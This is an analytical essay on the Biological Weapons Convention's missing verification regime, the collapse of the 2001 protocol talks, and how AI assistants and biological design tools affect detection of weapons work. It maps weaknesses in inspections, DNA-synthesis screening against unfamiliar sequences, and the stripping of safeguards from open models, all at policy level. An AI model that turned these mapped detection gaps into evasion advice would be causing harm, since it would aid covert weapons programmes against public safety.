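# The Biological Weapons Convention's Missing Verification System in the Age of AI

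## What the Convention bans and how it is policed today

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, which are disease-causing organisms, or toxins produced by living things, held for use against people, animals or crops. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. It has 189 states parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons, and several governments that joined it reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

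The Convention has no inspectors, and states have broken it. The Soviet Union helped to draft the text, then ran a large secret weapons programme that lasted until at least 1992. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, built a smaller one in the 1980s. Defectors exposed the first programme, and UN inspectors uncovered the second using special powers the Security Council granted after the 1991 Gulf War. The Convention's own procedures detected neither. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the treaty's meetings, still counts it a partial success in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), because biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators feared. He gives the Convention a major part of the credit, though it is hard to tell how much of that restraint governments would have shown without it.

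### A ban without a list

Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins in types or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The article does not list banned organisms, so whether an agent is banned depends on its purpose and quantity. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

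The Convention allows a company to grow the bacterium that causes anthrax to make a vaccine, and a defence laboratory to keep a dangerous strain to test whether the vaccine works. A ministry that grows the same strain to fill bombs breaks the treaty as soon as it starts. A laboratory also breaks it by keeping more of the bacterium than its tests could plausibly require.

The criterion remains useful because it covers organisms that nobody knew of in 1972 and organisms that nobody has made yet, but it makes compliance hard to check. Much of the relevant work is dual use, meaning that the same equipment, strain or skill can serve peaceful or hostile ends. A visitor who finds a fermenter and a freezer full of pathogens cannot tell from these alone whether the owner is violating the Convention, because that depends on what the owner intends to do with them.

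The difficulty of proving intent does not by itself rule out inspection. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a competition paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, seems to go too far in attributing the lack of a verification system to this difficulty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also relies on intent, and it has had inspectors since 1997. Its negotiators kept the broad ban and added lists of chemicals that determine what a state must declare and what inspectors may count. Counting works less well in biology, where a small culture can grow into a large one.

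### What verification would mean

Verification means agreed procedures for gathering and judging information on whether states keep to the ban. Compliance means that a state actually meets its obligations, and a state can comply fully even when nobody can confirm it.

Under the chemical treaty, for example, each member declares any weapons it holds and the industrial plants that make or use listed chemicals, and it updates the declaration every year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, then make routine visits to the declared sites and compare each plant and its records with the declaration.

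A cheating government would leave the incriminating site off the form, so the treaty also allows challenge inspections. Any member can demand that inspectors go at short notice to any place on another member's territory. The accused government may shield unrelated secrets but may not refuse the visit. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No government used this right in the treaty's first 25 years, so in practice even the stronger regime has relied on routine visits.

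The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent system. It requires no one to declare a facility and gives no one the right to visit one. No international organisation exists to implement it, a contrast that the treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, draws in its background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). States have a few separate tools instead.

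### National law, consultation and complaint

Article IV requires each state to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work at home. Governments choose the means, such as criminal law, laboratory licences and export controls. VERTIC, a London organisation that keeps a database of more than 1,500 such laws and regulations, concluded in 2023 that gaps remained.

National regulators visit laboratories and check that inventories, access logs and equipment records agree, which is the closest the regime comes to day-to-day inspection. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe the work as slow, largely manual and dependent on people who know each site. The visits are periodic, and regulators in several countries postponed many of them during the COVID-19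 pandemic.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, reinforces the national duty by requiring all UN members to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Of 193 members, 185 have submitted the required first report, but only 38 have submitted an action plan. These measures can work against a terrorist cell or a rogue employee, but they fail when the government itself is the violator, because it controls the inspectors, police and prosecutors.

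A state that suspects another can turn to Article V, which obliges the parties to consult and cooperate in solving problems. States parties take major decisions by consensus at Review Conferences, held roughly every five years. The 1986 and 1991 conferences set up a procedure that lets any state party call a formal consultative meeting of the whole membership, and two have done so.

Cuba was the first, in 1997, when it accused the United States of releasing a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft that crossed the island in October 1996. The United States answered that the pilot had released smoke so that another plane could see him. Delegations met in Geneva in August 1997, and some governments sent written comments. In December the British chairman reported that the delegations could not reach a definite conclusion because of the technical complexity of the matter and the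 time that had passed. The meeting had no power to send anyone to examine the fields or the aircraft.

Russia called the second meeting in 2022, months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that laboratories there were doing weapons work with American support. Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories did public health work. The delegations argued for several days without agreeing on a finding.

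Russia then became the first state to use Article VI, which lets a state party complain to the UN Security Council and obliges all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council decides to start. On 2 November 2022 the Council voted on a Russian draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without the three vetoes.

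The result was probably right on the merits. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had told the Council in March of that year that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. The Council decided the matter by a vote, and nobody examined a laboratory. As a result, the accused were never formally cleared and Russia remained free to repeat the claim. A well-founded complaint against one of the five permanent members or a close ally would very likely end the same way.

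### When someone reports an attack

The UN can investigate suspected use of biological weapons on site through the Secretary-General's Mechanism, a procedure outside the Convention. The General Assembly backed it in 1987 and the Security Council in 1988. Any UN member can report a suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. If the Secretary-General decides to act, he assembles a team from a roster of government-nominated experts. The team travels to the site, interviews witnesses and patients, and collects samples. Laboratories from a similar roster analyse the samples, and the team reports its findings.

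The mechanism's great advantage over Article VI is that it is not subject to a veto. But it covers only the use of weapons, so the Secretary-General cannot investigate a state under it for developing or stockpiling a weapon without releasing it. The team also needs a country's consent to enter.

Its missions to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and to Syria in 2013 all concerned chemical weapons, and in Syria the UN could borrow trained inspectors from the OPCW, which also maintains a network of designated laboratories. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the network gained four members in 2024 and had at least one in every region by the end of the year. In a biological case, the World Health Organization could help with the outbreak, but there is no biological inspectorate from which the UN could borrow inspectors.

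### Yearly reports

Everything so far starts with a suspicion. Confidence-building measures are meant to keep suspicions from forming. States parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and they have since widened and revised the forms. By 15 April each state is supposed to report on:

- its research centres and laboratories, and its biodefence programme
- outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins
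- its policy on publishing research
- its relevant laws and regulations
- past offensive or defensive weapons research
- its vaccine production plants

The secretariat's chief, Daniel Feakes (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*, called them the treaty's only formal tool for promoting transparency. Many states leave it unused. Smith and colleagues give the record as of mid-2025, from the secretariat's own count:

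| Reporting record | States parties | Share of 189 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year since 2020 | 60 | 32% |
| Some years since 2020 | 76 | 40% |
| Only before 2020 | 18 | 9.5% |
| Never, since the exchange began in 1987 | 35 | 19% |

The number of reports is rising. The BWC Implementation Support Unit had received 108 by 12 September 2025 and expected the year's total to exceed the record of 113. An electronic platform in service since 2024 holds every report since 1987.

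Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mostly to thin capacity and administrative burden, so being among the 35 is not in itself grounds for suspicion. A national contact person has to gather data from health, agriculture, defence and interior ministries without having authority over them, and in a small government may have many other duties. A full set of reports does little to prove compliance either. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from 1987, while it was running its secret programme. Nobody has the job of checking a report against the laboratory it describes, so the system works best between governments with little to hide.

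States also report on their own compliance at Review Conferences, but even fewer take part. In 2022, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were the only states parties in the Middle East to report.

### The Implementation Support Unit

The Implementation Support Unit, the Convention's small secretariat, collects the yearly reports. The treaty had no permanent staff for its first three decades in force. The 2006 Review Conference created the Unit, inside the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, to run the treaty's meetings, help states carry out their obligations, recruit new members and manage the exchange of reports. Later conferences added a database that matches offers of assistance with requests. None of these tasks includes judging whether a state complies.

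The Unit is still not permanent. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023), Feakes reminded delegates in December 2023 that every Review Conference must decide whether to renew it. The 2022 conference renewed it until 2027 and raised its staff from three to four, as CBW Events reported. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five Unit officers and an intern at the December 2025 meeting. Voluntary contributions pay for some of the Unit's extra activities and may also fund the fifth officer.

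The Unit depends on the states parties for its core costs. UNODA's *Financial Matters* explains that the Convention receives nothing from the UN's regular budget and that members divide the costs using an adjusted version of the UN's scale of dues. Some pay late or not at all. In 2017 unpaid dues threatened to close the Unit, as Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (2017) recounts, and the Russian, British and American ambassadors jointly wrote to the other members to demand payment. A year later states cut a day from the formal part of their annual meeting and set up a reserve fund to cover late dues. The fund held roughly $275,000 by November 2019, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project.

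In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that the body responsible for the Convention's ban on biological weapons has "an annual budget of just $1.4 million—less than the average McDonald's restaurant".

Ord's comparison is correct. In 2018 McDonald's spent about $8.3 billion running about 2,950 of its own restaurants, or $2.8 million each, and each took in about $3.4 million in sales. The treaty cost half as much to run as one restaurant. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because the $1.4 million also paid for the treaty's meetings and the Unit's own share was smaller. By 2024 the average running cost of a restaurant had risen to about $4 million, so one added post in Geneva will not have closed the gap.

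The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is a fairer comparison than a restaurant. It has around 500 staff and spends a little over €80 million a year. That spending reflects what its 2024 performance report (OPCW, 2025) describes as a significant budget increase for 2024 and 2025, after inflation had eroded the budget for more than a decade. Even if the Convention's budget had doubled since Ord wrote, the OPCW's would still be about thirty times as large.

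The philosopher David Thorstad disputes Ord's estimate of a one-in-thirty chance that an engineered pandemic brings existential catastrophe by 2100. Yet Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, largely accepts Ord's account of the treaty, including the tiny staff and the lack of any effective means of monitoring. These positions are compatible because the Convention's small budget and other weaknesses are little evidence of how likely anyone is to try to build a pandemic weapon, or to succeed.

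More money would help the Convention in places. Feakes told delegates in 2023 that steadier core funding would let the Unit do more to build up national capacity, and if Smith and colleagues are right about why states fail to report, that added capacity should lead to more reports. But the OPCW is expensive because its members gave it inspections to carry out. Even with the OPCW's budget, the Unit would have no right to enter a laboratory, take a sample or find a state in breach. Only the states parties can grant those rights, and their attempt to negotiate them broke down in 2001.

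## How the inspection protocol would have worked and why it failed

The push for inspectors grew stronger in the early 1990s, when governments learned how thoroughly the Soviet Union and Iraq had hidden their biological weapons programs.

### Two hidden programmes

The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three depositaries, the governments that hold its official copies. When it joined in 1975, it was already building Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that did weapons work under cover of making medicines. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and repeated that explanation when the United States asked about the outbreak the next year. Moscow maintained it until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Western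 governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

UN inspectors in Iraq needed four years to uncover the biological weapons programme, even with their special powers. Iraqi officials claimed that Al Hakam, their main production site, was an animal-feed plant. The inspectors disproved this largely by checking purchases. Iraq had imported much more nutrient medium for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and it could not account for the rest. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents, but it admitted filling weapons with them only after the head of its weapons programmes defected that August. Kadlec wrote in *First, Do No Harm* that Iraq had produced large quantities of anthrax and botulinum toxin and deployed them in weapons.

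Both sides of the later dispute could cite Iraq as evidence. Determined inspectors with access to trade records had exposed its hidden programme, but Iraq had resisted them for years despite its defeat and the sanctions against it.

### What the experts concluded

In September 1991 the Convention's third Review Conference set up a group of government experts, VEREX, to study possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, chaired its four sessions in 1992 and 1993. The group looked for measures that could show whether a state was making or keeping biological agents without a peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. The experts judged each measure by the information it would yield or miss, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, its cost, and its effect on research and trade secrets.

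VEREX assessed 21 measures. Its first list included 12 off-site measures, such as declarations, satellite imagery and the monitoring of scientific publications. The other nine required people or instruments on site, for example to interview staff, audit records, take samples or monitor a plant continuously.

In the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), the experts agreed that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying. Some measures, used alone, could not distinguish banned from permitted work at all. The experts had more hope for combinations of measures and examined five as examples. One combined declarations, shared information, satellite images and visual inspection. An inspector who has a plant's declaration knows what she should find there, and a satellite image may reveal a building that the declaration left out.

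The experts found that some limitations remained in every combination of measures, and that combining measures could make limitations worse. They concluded that some measures would help strengthen the Convention, which is a much weaker claim than saying biology can be verified.

A special conference of the states parties took up the report in 1994. Delegates noted that this was their first chance to bring in political considerations. They created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. Under its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, measures were to cover "all relevant facilities and activities" while being reliable, cheap and as unintrusive as possible. It would have been hard to meet all these requirements at once.

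The Ad Hoc Group met from 1995, again with Tóth as chair. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", in which square brackets marked disputed wording. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that about 1,400 brackets remained in spring 2001. On 30 March, Tóth proposed his own 210-page draft protocol, with a compromise on every open point.

### What states would have declared, and to whom

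Within 180 days of joining the protocol, each state would have declared any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and its entry into the Convention, along with its biodefence work of the previous ten years. Every April it would then have declared its current biodefence programme and several kinds of site:

- maximum-containment laboratories
- high-containment laboratories larger than 100 square metres that made vaccines or genetically modified listed agents
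- containment facilities for plant diseases, above the same size
- sites doing certain other work with listed agents and toxins
- vaccine plants and some other production plants

Small biodefence facilities would have been exempt. The list of agents would only have determined what states had to declare, so the ban would have stayed as broad as Article I made it. A state that failed to declare would first have lost access to other states' declarations, and could later have lost its vote.

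The draft would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons with a staff of about 250, according to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*. All members would have met once a year. An Executive Council of 51 states, with seats divided by region, would have decided on contested visits and investigations, and a technical secretariat would have carried them out.

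### One vaccine plant

If a company made a livestock vaccine in a plant large enough to fall under the declaration rules, its government would have submitted a form describing the plant each April. The plant would then have entered a lottery for "transparency visits". The secretariat could have made 60 to 90 of these a year worldwide, with no more than seven in any one country, so a plant in a country with 70 eligible sites would have been visited about once in ten years at most. Many factories that made drugs and antibiotics would have been exempt from the lottery until at least the protocol's first review conference.

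If the lottery picked the plant, it would have had 14 days' notice. Up to four visitors would have compared the site with the form. They could normally have brought cameras, voice recorders, computers and protective equipment, but only the hosts could have operated the cameras. The hosts would also have decided how much the visitors saw. According to Rissanen, some delegations were frustrated that the visitors could not even record a refusal of access in their final report.

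If another government had noticed something odd in the declaration, such as equipment far beyond what the stated output needed, it could have asked for a written explanation, due within 30 days, and then for a meeting. If doubts remained, the organisation's director-general could have suggested that the host offer a "clarification visit". If the host made no offer within 21 days, the Executive Council could have imposed a visit with seven days' notice, either by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. A government that used all the time allowed could have kept visitors out for 58 days, plus however long the meetings and the vote took.

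A government that believed the plant was making weapons could have requested an investigation instead. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, set out the voting rules, which depended on the accusation:

| Request | Default | Council vote needed to change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged weapons use on the accuser's own territory | Goes ahead | Three-quarters to stop it |
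| Alleged weapons use on another state's territory | Goes ahead | Simple majority to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the accuser's own territory | Goes ahead | Two-thirds to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Does not go ahead | Simple majority to start it |
| Suspect facility | Does not go ahead | Simple majority to start it |

The vaccine plant falls in the last row. With all 51 members voting, the accuser would have needed 26 votes, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty needs no vote to go ahead. If the vote passed, up to 25 investigators could have arrived on 12 hours' notice. The host would have had to let them into the plant within 108 hours of that notice, and they could have stayed for 84 hours. The host could have covered sensitive equipment, closed off unrelated rooms and refused sampling, though it was supposed to offer other evidence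 of its innocence.

A careful violator would have had time to prepare at every stage. But a plant that diverted some of its capacity to weapons would have had to keep its staffing, equipment and output consistent, year after year, with declarations that any government in the system could have read.

### The collapse

By the end of the April–May 2001 session, about forty countries had accepted Tóth's draft as the basis for finishing the talks. The American delegation said almost nothing while the new George W. Bush administration reviewed its policy.

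On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft, and that "no modification" of its mechanisms would make them work. That same day, the Indian ambassador, Rakesh Sood, was still expressing confidence that the group would conclude a protocol (*Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, 2001). The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

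The Review Conference that November and December was supposed to adopt the finished protocol. Delegates instead negotiated a general declaration. By the last morning, 7 December, the text was complete except for some disputed wording, and the journal Disarmament Diplomacy published it as *The Draft Final Declaration* (2002). The United States then proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other governments refused, and the conference suspended for a year to avoid failing outright. When it resumed in November 2002, states settled for annual meetings on narrower topics.

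### Would violators have escaped?

Mahley's main argument in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was that the system would miss violators. He said chemical inspectors can work from a list of plants because weapons precursors need recognisable facilities and economics limits their number, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could turn to weapons work. He put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and said they changed too often for any inventory to stay accurate. States would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and visitors would see a random sample of those, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat. He called this "twice-removed randomness" and thought it would not deter cheating.

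Pearson and colleagues thought the declaration rules picked out the sites that mattered most and dropped those of little relevance, so the selection was far from random. They expected visits to build confidence over time, and they counted on investigations when someone suspected a violation. Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther, in *A Tough Call*, expected the draft to have the more modest benefit of improving compliance among willing states. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, conceded in *An Essential First Step* that verification is very difficult in biology. But he told a House subcommittee that completing the protocol would improve American security, at the same hearing where Mahley presented *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

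Mahley seems right about the visits. The lottery favoured countries with many declared sites, and two weeks' notice would have given anyone violating the convention time to remove the evidence. His broader claim is harder to accept. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield useful, accurate or complete information, but he did not explain how his government had reached that finding. Iraq seems to count against it, although the inspectors there had powers that no state would have granted in a treaty.

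The United States also caused some of the gaps. Rissanen reported that it had tried to limit what states must declare about biodefence, and Mahley acknowledged that the draft met several of these American demands. But he said there was no good place to set the limit, because declarations full enough to expose a violator would also expose legitimate defence secrets.

### Would secrets have leaked?

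Mahley worried about companies as well as defence laboratories. He argued that a plant's capacity can reveal the size of a market, and its equipment layout can reveal how a firm gets more product at lower cost. A firm could hide these things from visitors, but that might look suspicious and invite false accusations from rivals. He added that the United States had the most to lose because it had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks.

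The draft's supporters could point to the host's control over access and to two trials from the VEREX years. The Netherlands and Canada jointly ran a practice inspection at a large vaccine facility, and Britain ran one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. This evidence is real but thin, because there were only two sites and the governments that ran the trials also judged the results. VEREX said that protecting trade secrets needed more work.

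Mahley's claims that visits would reveal nothing about weapons and far too much about business don't contradict each other, since a visitor can see how a production line is arranged without learning what its owner intends to grow in it. A stronger objection to Mahley is that the draft let hosts restrict a visit almost as much as they liked. But this also weakens the case for the protocol, because every restriction made the visits less useful.

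### Would export controls have weakened?

The United States and other exporters coordinate their controls on sensitive biological equipment and organisms through an informal club called the Australia Group. China and Iran wanted the protocol to replace it with a system open to all members, and several other developing countries wanted a way to contest refused sales. Mahley quoted one delegation's demand that all parallel export controls be dissolved once the protocol took force. He said the United States would not accept any weakening of its existing tools.

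Tóth's draft required states to regulate transfers, report yearly totals for exports of certain equipment and review these rules later. It did not include a common export-control system or a procedure for overturning refusals. Pearson and colleagues considered this arrangement a reasonable compromise. Their reply to Mahley's whole statement, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), called the decision a huge mistake in its subtitle.

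They had the stronger case on the draft's actual text, since Mahley was mostly attacking demands that Tóth had left out. But others outside Washington shared his worry. Italy objected that the draft would let buyers question national export decisions, and the European Union opposed the formal consultations it proposed on transfers.

### Who else had doubts

Other governments also had serious objections. China called parts of the draft one-sided and disliked its rules on clarification visits, investigations and trade. In May, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka asked to go back to the rolling text. Russia wanted fuller definitions of key terms, which others feared would open loopholes in the ban. Iran proposed that the protocol take effect only after 50 listed states with advanced biology had ratified it, which would have given each of those states a veto.

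The European Union supported the draft but thought it too weak in places. It wanted every investigation, including those of facilities, to go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. Several developing countries wanted each investigation to go ahead only if the council voted to approve it.

Parts of the pharmaceutical industry also opposed intrusive checks. The Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* noted that the draft initially exempted many large drug makers from transparency visits, but the US government still objected on commercial grounds.

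The American rejection ended the talks before anyone could find out whether the other disputes could be resolved. In early May, Tóth had counted 25 negotiating days left, and at the end of that session he reported that positions on export controls were still "very far apart". Negotiators seem unlikely to have finished a protocol that year even with American support. But the United States went further than the other critics by rejecting the whole approach as well as the text.

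### Can biology be verified better now?

One of Mahley's premises has probably grown stronger since 2001. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024), of the UN's disarmament research institute, counted some 17,000 institutions that published biology papers in 2022 alone. He thinks routine inspections may be technically possible, but leaves open how much confidence they would add and whether states would pay for them. Limits on quantity would help little, because a stock below the limit could grow past it within hours. A list of agents could focus inspections, as it would have in 2001, but would miss new ones.

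The tools have improved too. In microbial forensics, investigators study a microbe for clues to its origin. They can compare its genome with those of related strains to trace its ancestry and look for signs of engineering. *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, also lists isotope analysis and portable DNA sequencers that inspectors could use on site. These methods would make a field investigation much more informative than it would have been in 2001. However, they need a sample, and under Tóth's draft the host of a facility investigation could have refused to allow sampling.

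Open-source analysis does not require the host state's permission. Analysts can compare a state's declarations with its scientists' publications, patents, trade records and satellite images of its sites. Zakaria and Naik would add the reports that states already send to the World Health Organization and under Resolution 1540. A similar method worked in Iraq, where purchases did not match the official account. It works less well against a programme that publishes nothing and buys its supplies domestically, and an odd purchase may have an innocent explanation.

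Zakaria and Naik think that many of the 21 VEREX measures now overlap and would be intrusive if used together. They propose grading states on their reporting and safeguards. But they concede that not all biological research can be verified, that weapons work could be done in ordinary or small laboratories, and that their grades could not establish a violation. They think only the investigation of an outbreak could do that. If so, a state that stockpiled a weapon and never released it could keep a top grade indefinitely. Their view seems too pessimistic, since UN inspectors worked out what Al Hakam was for without an outbreak to investigate.

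Revill concedes that no affordable and politically acceptable system could guarantee the detection of every biological weapon. He still expects a combination of measures to give states considerably more confidence in one another, and VEREX reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Neither his paper nor Zakaria and Naik's offers a technical test for intent, on which Article I depends. Zakaria and Naik would allow an investigation to find that nobody can clearly judge what the state intended.

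## What AI changes for detecting biological weapons work

The Convention already bans any biological weapon that AI might help design. Under the general purpose criterion, a new virus is as illegal as anthrax if a state makes it for hostile use, so states do not need to amend Article I. But AI may change the chance that anyone notices a violation.

### Assistants and design tools

General AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from enormous amounts of text. In biology, they mostly spread existing know-how by explaining papers, helping to plan work and suggesting why an experiment went wrong. This can help a beginner catch up with what experts know. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or propose proteins, genes or whole genomes, some of which have never existed in nature. These tools are most useful to people who can already build and test what they propose.

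AI assistants and biological design tools are starting to merge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, describes assistants that run design tools for the user through ordinary conversation. Researchers have barely studied how much this helps people without training.

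Biological design tools are much harder to control than AI assistants. Companies run the leading assistants on their own computers, so they can refuse requests, keep records and ban users. Anyone can download most design tools, and the developer then has no record of how people use them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

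Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The risk is probably smaller than that figure suggests, because many of the tools may not need safeguards. Chan and colleagues cite a count in which analysts examined 57 leading tools closely and rated 23% as having high potential for misuse. About eight of those tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Even eight is a problem, because users can remove a model's safeguards once they have downloaded it.

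### Sixteen new viruses

The clearest demonstration of a design tool so far came from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Their Evo models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. In September 2025 the team posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, the first report of working virus genomes generated by AI. *Science* published the full paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026, so that month's headlines about AI-made viruses concerned work that had been public for nearly a year.

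Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. The team used a well-studied phage called ΦX174 as its template. It has only 11 genes and infects a harmless strain of *E. coli*. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The researchers had the DNA for nearly 300 of them made and tested it, and 16 worked. All 16 differed from every known natural phage. A mixture of them quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural phages failed. The team hopes such mixtures will one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

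A phage this small is very different from a virus that makes people ill. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and shown that it worked. They add that the working phage genomes were fairly similar to known ones. Evo 2's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* (2026), praised that choice but warned that further training could partly undo it. Chan and colleagues cite one study in which further training did so to a modest degree.

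AI already seems more useful for changing existing viruses than for inventing them. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes a gene-therapy company that used AI this year to redesign the coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry treatments into the brains of mice. Kaelber, who works on AI-aided bioengineering, thinks the tools now outperform experts at some tasks of this kind but cannot invent a virus from scratch.

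### What an inspector would have found

If the 2001 draft protocol had been in force, a university laboratory working with a harmless bacterium and its phages would probably have had nothing to declare, so it would never have been selected for a random visit.

An inspector who came anyway would have found freezers, incubators and orders for synthetic DNA, as in many biology departments. If the hosts had let her take samples, she could have sequenced the phages and checked that they matched the team's description. She could also have compared the DNA orders with the list of designs tested. These checks would have given her good evidence about what was in the freezers.

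The inspector would have learned much less about the designs. The team built fewer than 300 of the thousands of genomes the models generated, and the rest existed only as computer files. Somebody could have copied those files to another building or country without leaving a trace in the laboratory. Anyone can also download Evo 2 for free, according to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), so a hostile project could use the same model without any connection to Stanford.

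The best evidence that the team's purpose was peaceful was public, so an inspector could have read it without a visit. The team published its results, named its funders and tested the phages against resistant bacteria, as one would expect of people trying to develop a medicine. A visit would have been most useful if a sample had contradicted the published account.

Brian Hie, who leads the Stanford work, accepts that bad actors could use modified versions of Evo 2. He argues that existing pathogens are the greater danger because they are easier to obtain and produce, and that tools like Evo 2 will improve defences against natural and man-made outbreaks. He may well be right about the balance of risk, but that does not make it easier for an outsider to check what a particular user is doing.

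### Lists of known agents

Under the draft protocol, a list of agents would have helped determine which laboratories had to file declarations. Companies that make DNA to order compare customers' requests with a list of sequences known to be dangerous. Both methods work less well when an AI tool can propose a harmful agent or sequence that resembles nothing on either list.

Researchers have used AI to design proteins and phages with unfamiliar sequences. Chan and colleagues mention an AI-designed fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. Dangerous AI-designed human pathogens remain a prediction, because a virus would need several properties at once to cause a large outbreak, and an unfamiliar sequence alone does not provide them. Chan and colleagues are also concerned that known harmful functions could be rewritten in unfamiliar sequences, which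 a comparison with listed sequences may miss.

AI may cause fewer problems for investigators who trace a microbe's ancestry. The 16 phages all started from a known template, and an analyst comparing genomes would probably have recognised the family. One phage contains a protein from a distant relative, which might make a simple family tree misleading but might also lead an analyst to suspect human design.

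### Facilities and equipment

AI could reduce the laboratory work that a programme needs. Kaelber gives the example of proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. To get ten working proteins, a team would have had to make roughly 10,000 designs in 2022 but only 20 in 2025. He expects the team and budget needed to produce a new virus to shrink as well, though the phage project's success rate of about 5% suggests that whole viruses are still harder than single proteins.

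AI should shrink large-scale production much less. UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons program partly through its purchases of nutrient medium, and bacteria grown in bulk need that medium whether or not AI helped design them. A state that wanted to attack an army would still need munitions, trained units and field tests.

Small programmes were hard to find long before AI. Cross and Carus, who have both studied past weapons programmes, say in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect covert biological programmes, especially small ones. So AI may not make inspectors much worse at finding them. The more serious loss might be defectors. A defector exposed the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. If AI and laboratory robots let a state do the same research with twenty people, far fewer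 could expose it.

### Who has the skills

Governments have also relied on how few people could make a biological weapon. Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether AI assistants help novices do related but harmless work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared 153 people randomly assigned to use AI assistants or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) made the same comparison for work done entirely on a computer.

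| Measure | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all the core laboratory tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who stayed to the end | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |
| Accuracy on computer-based tasks overall | about 5% | over 17% |
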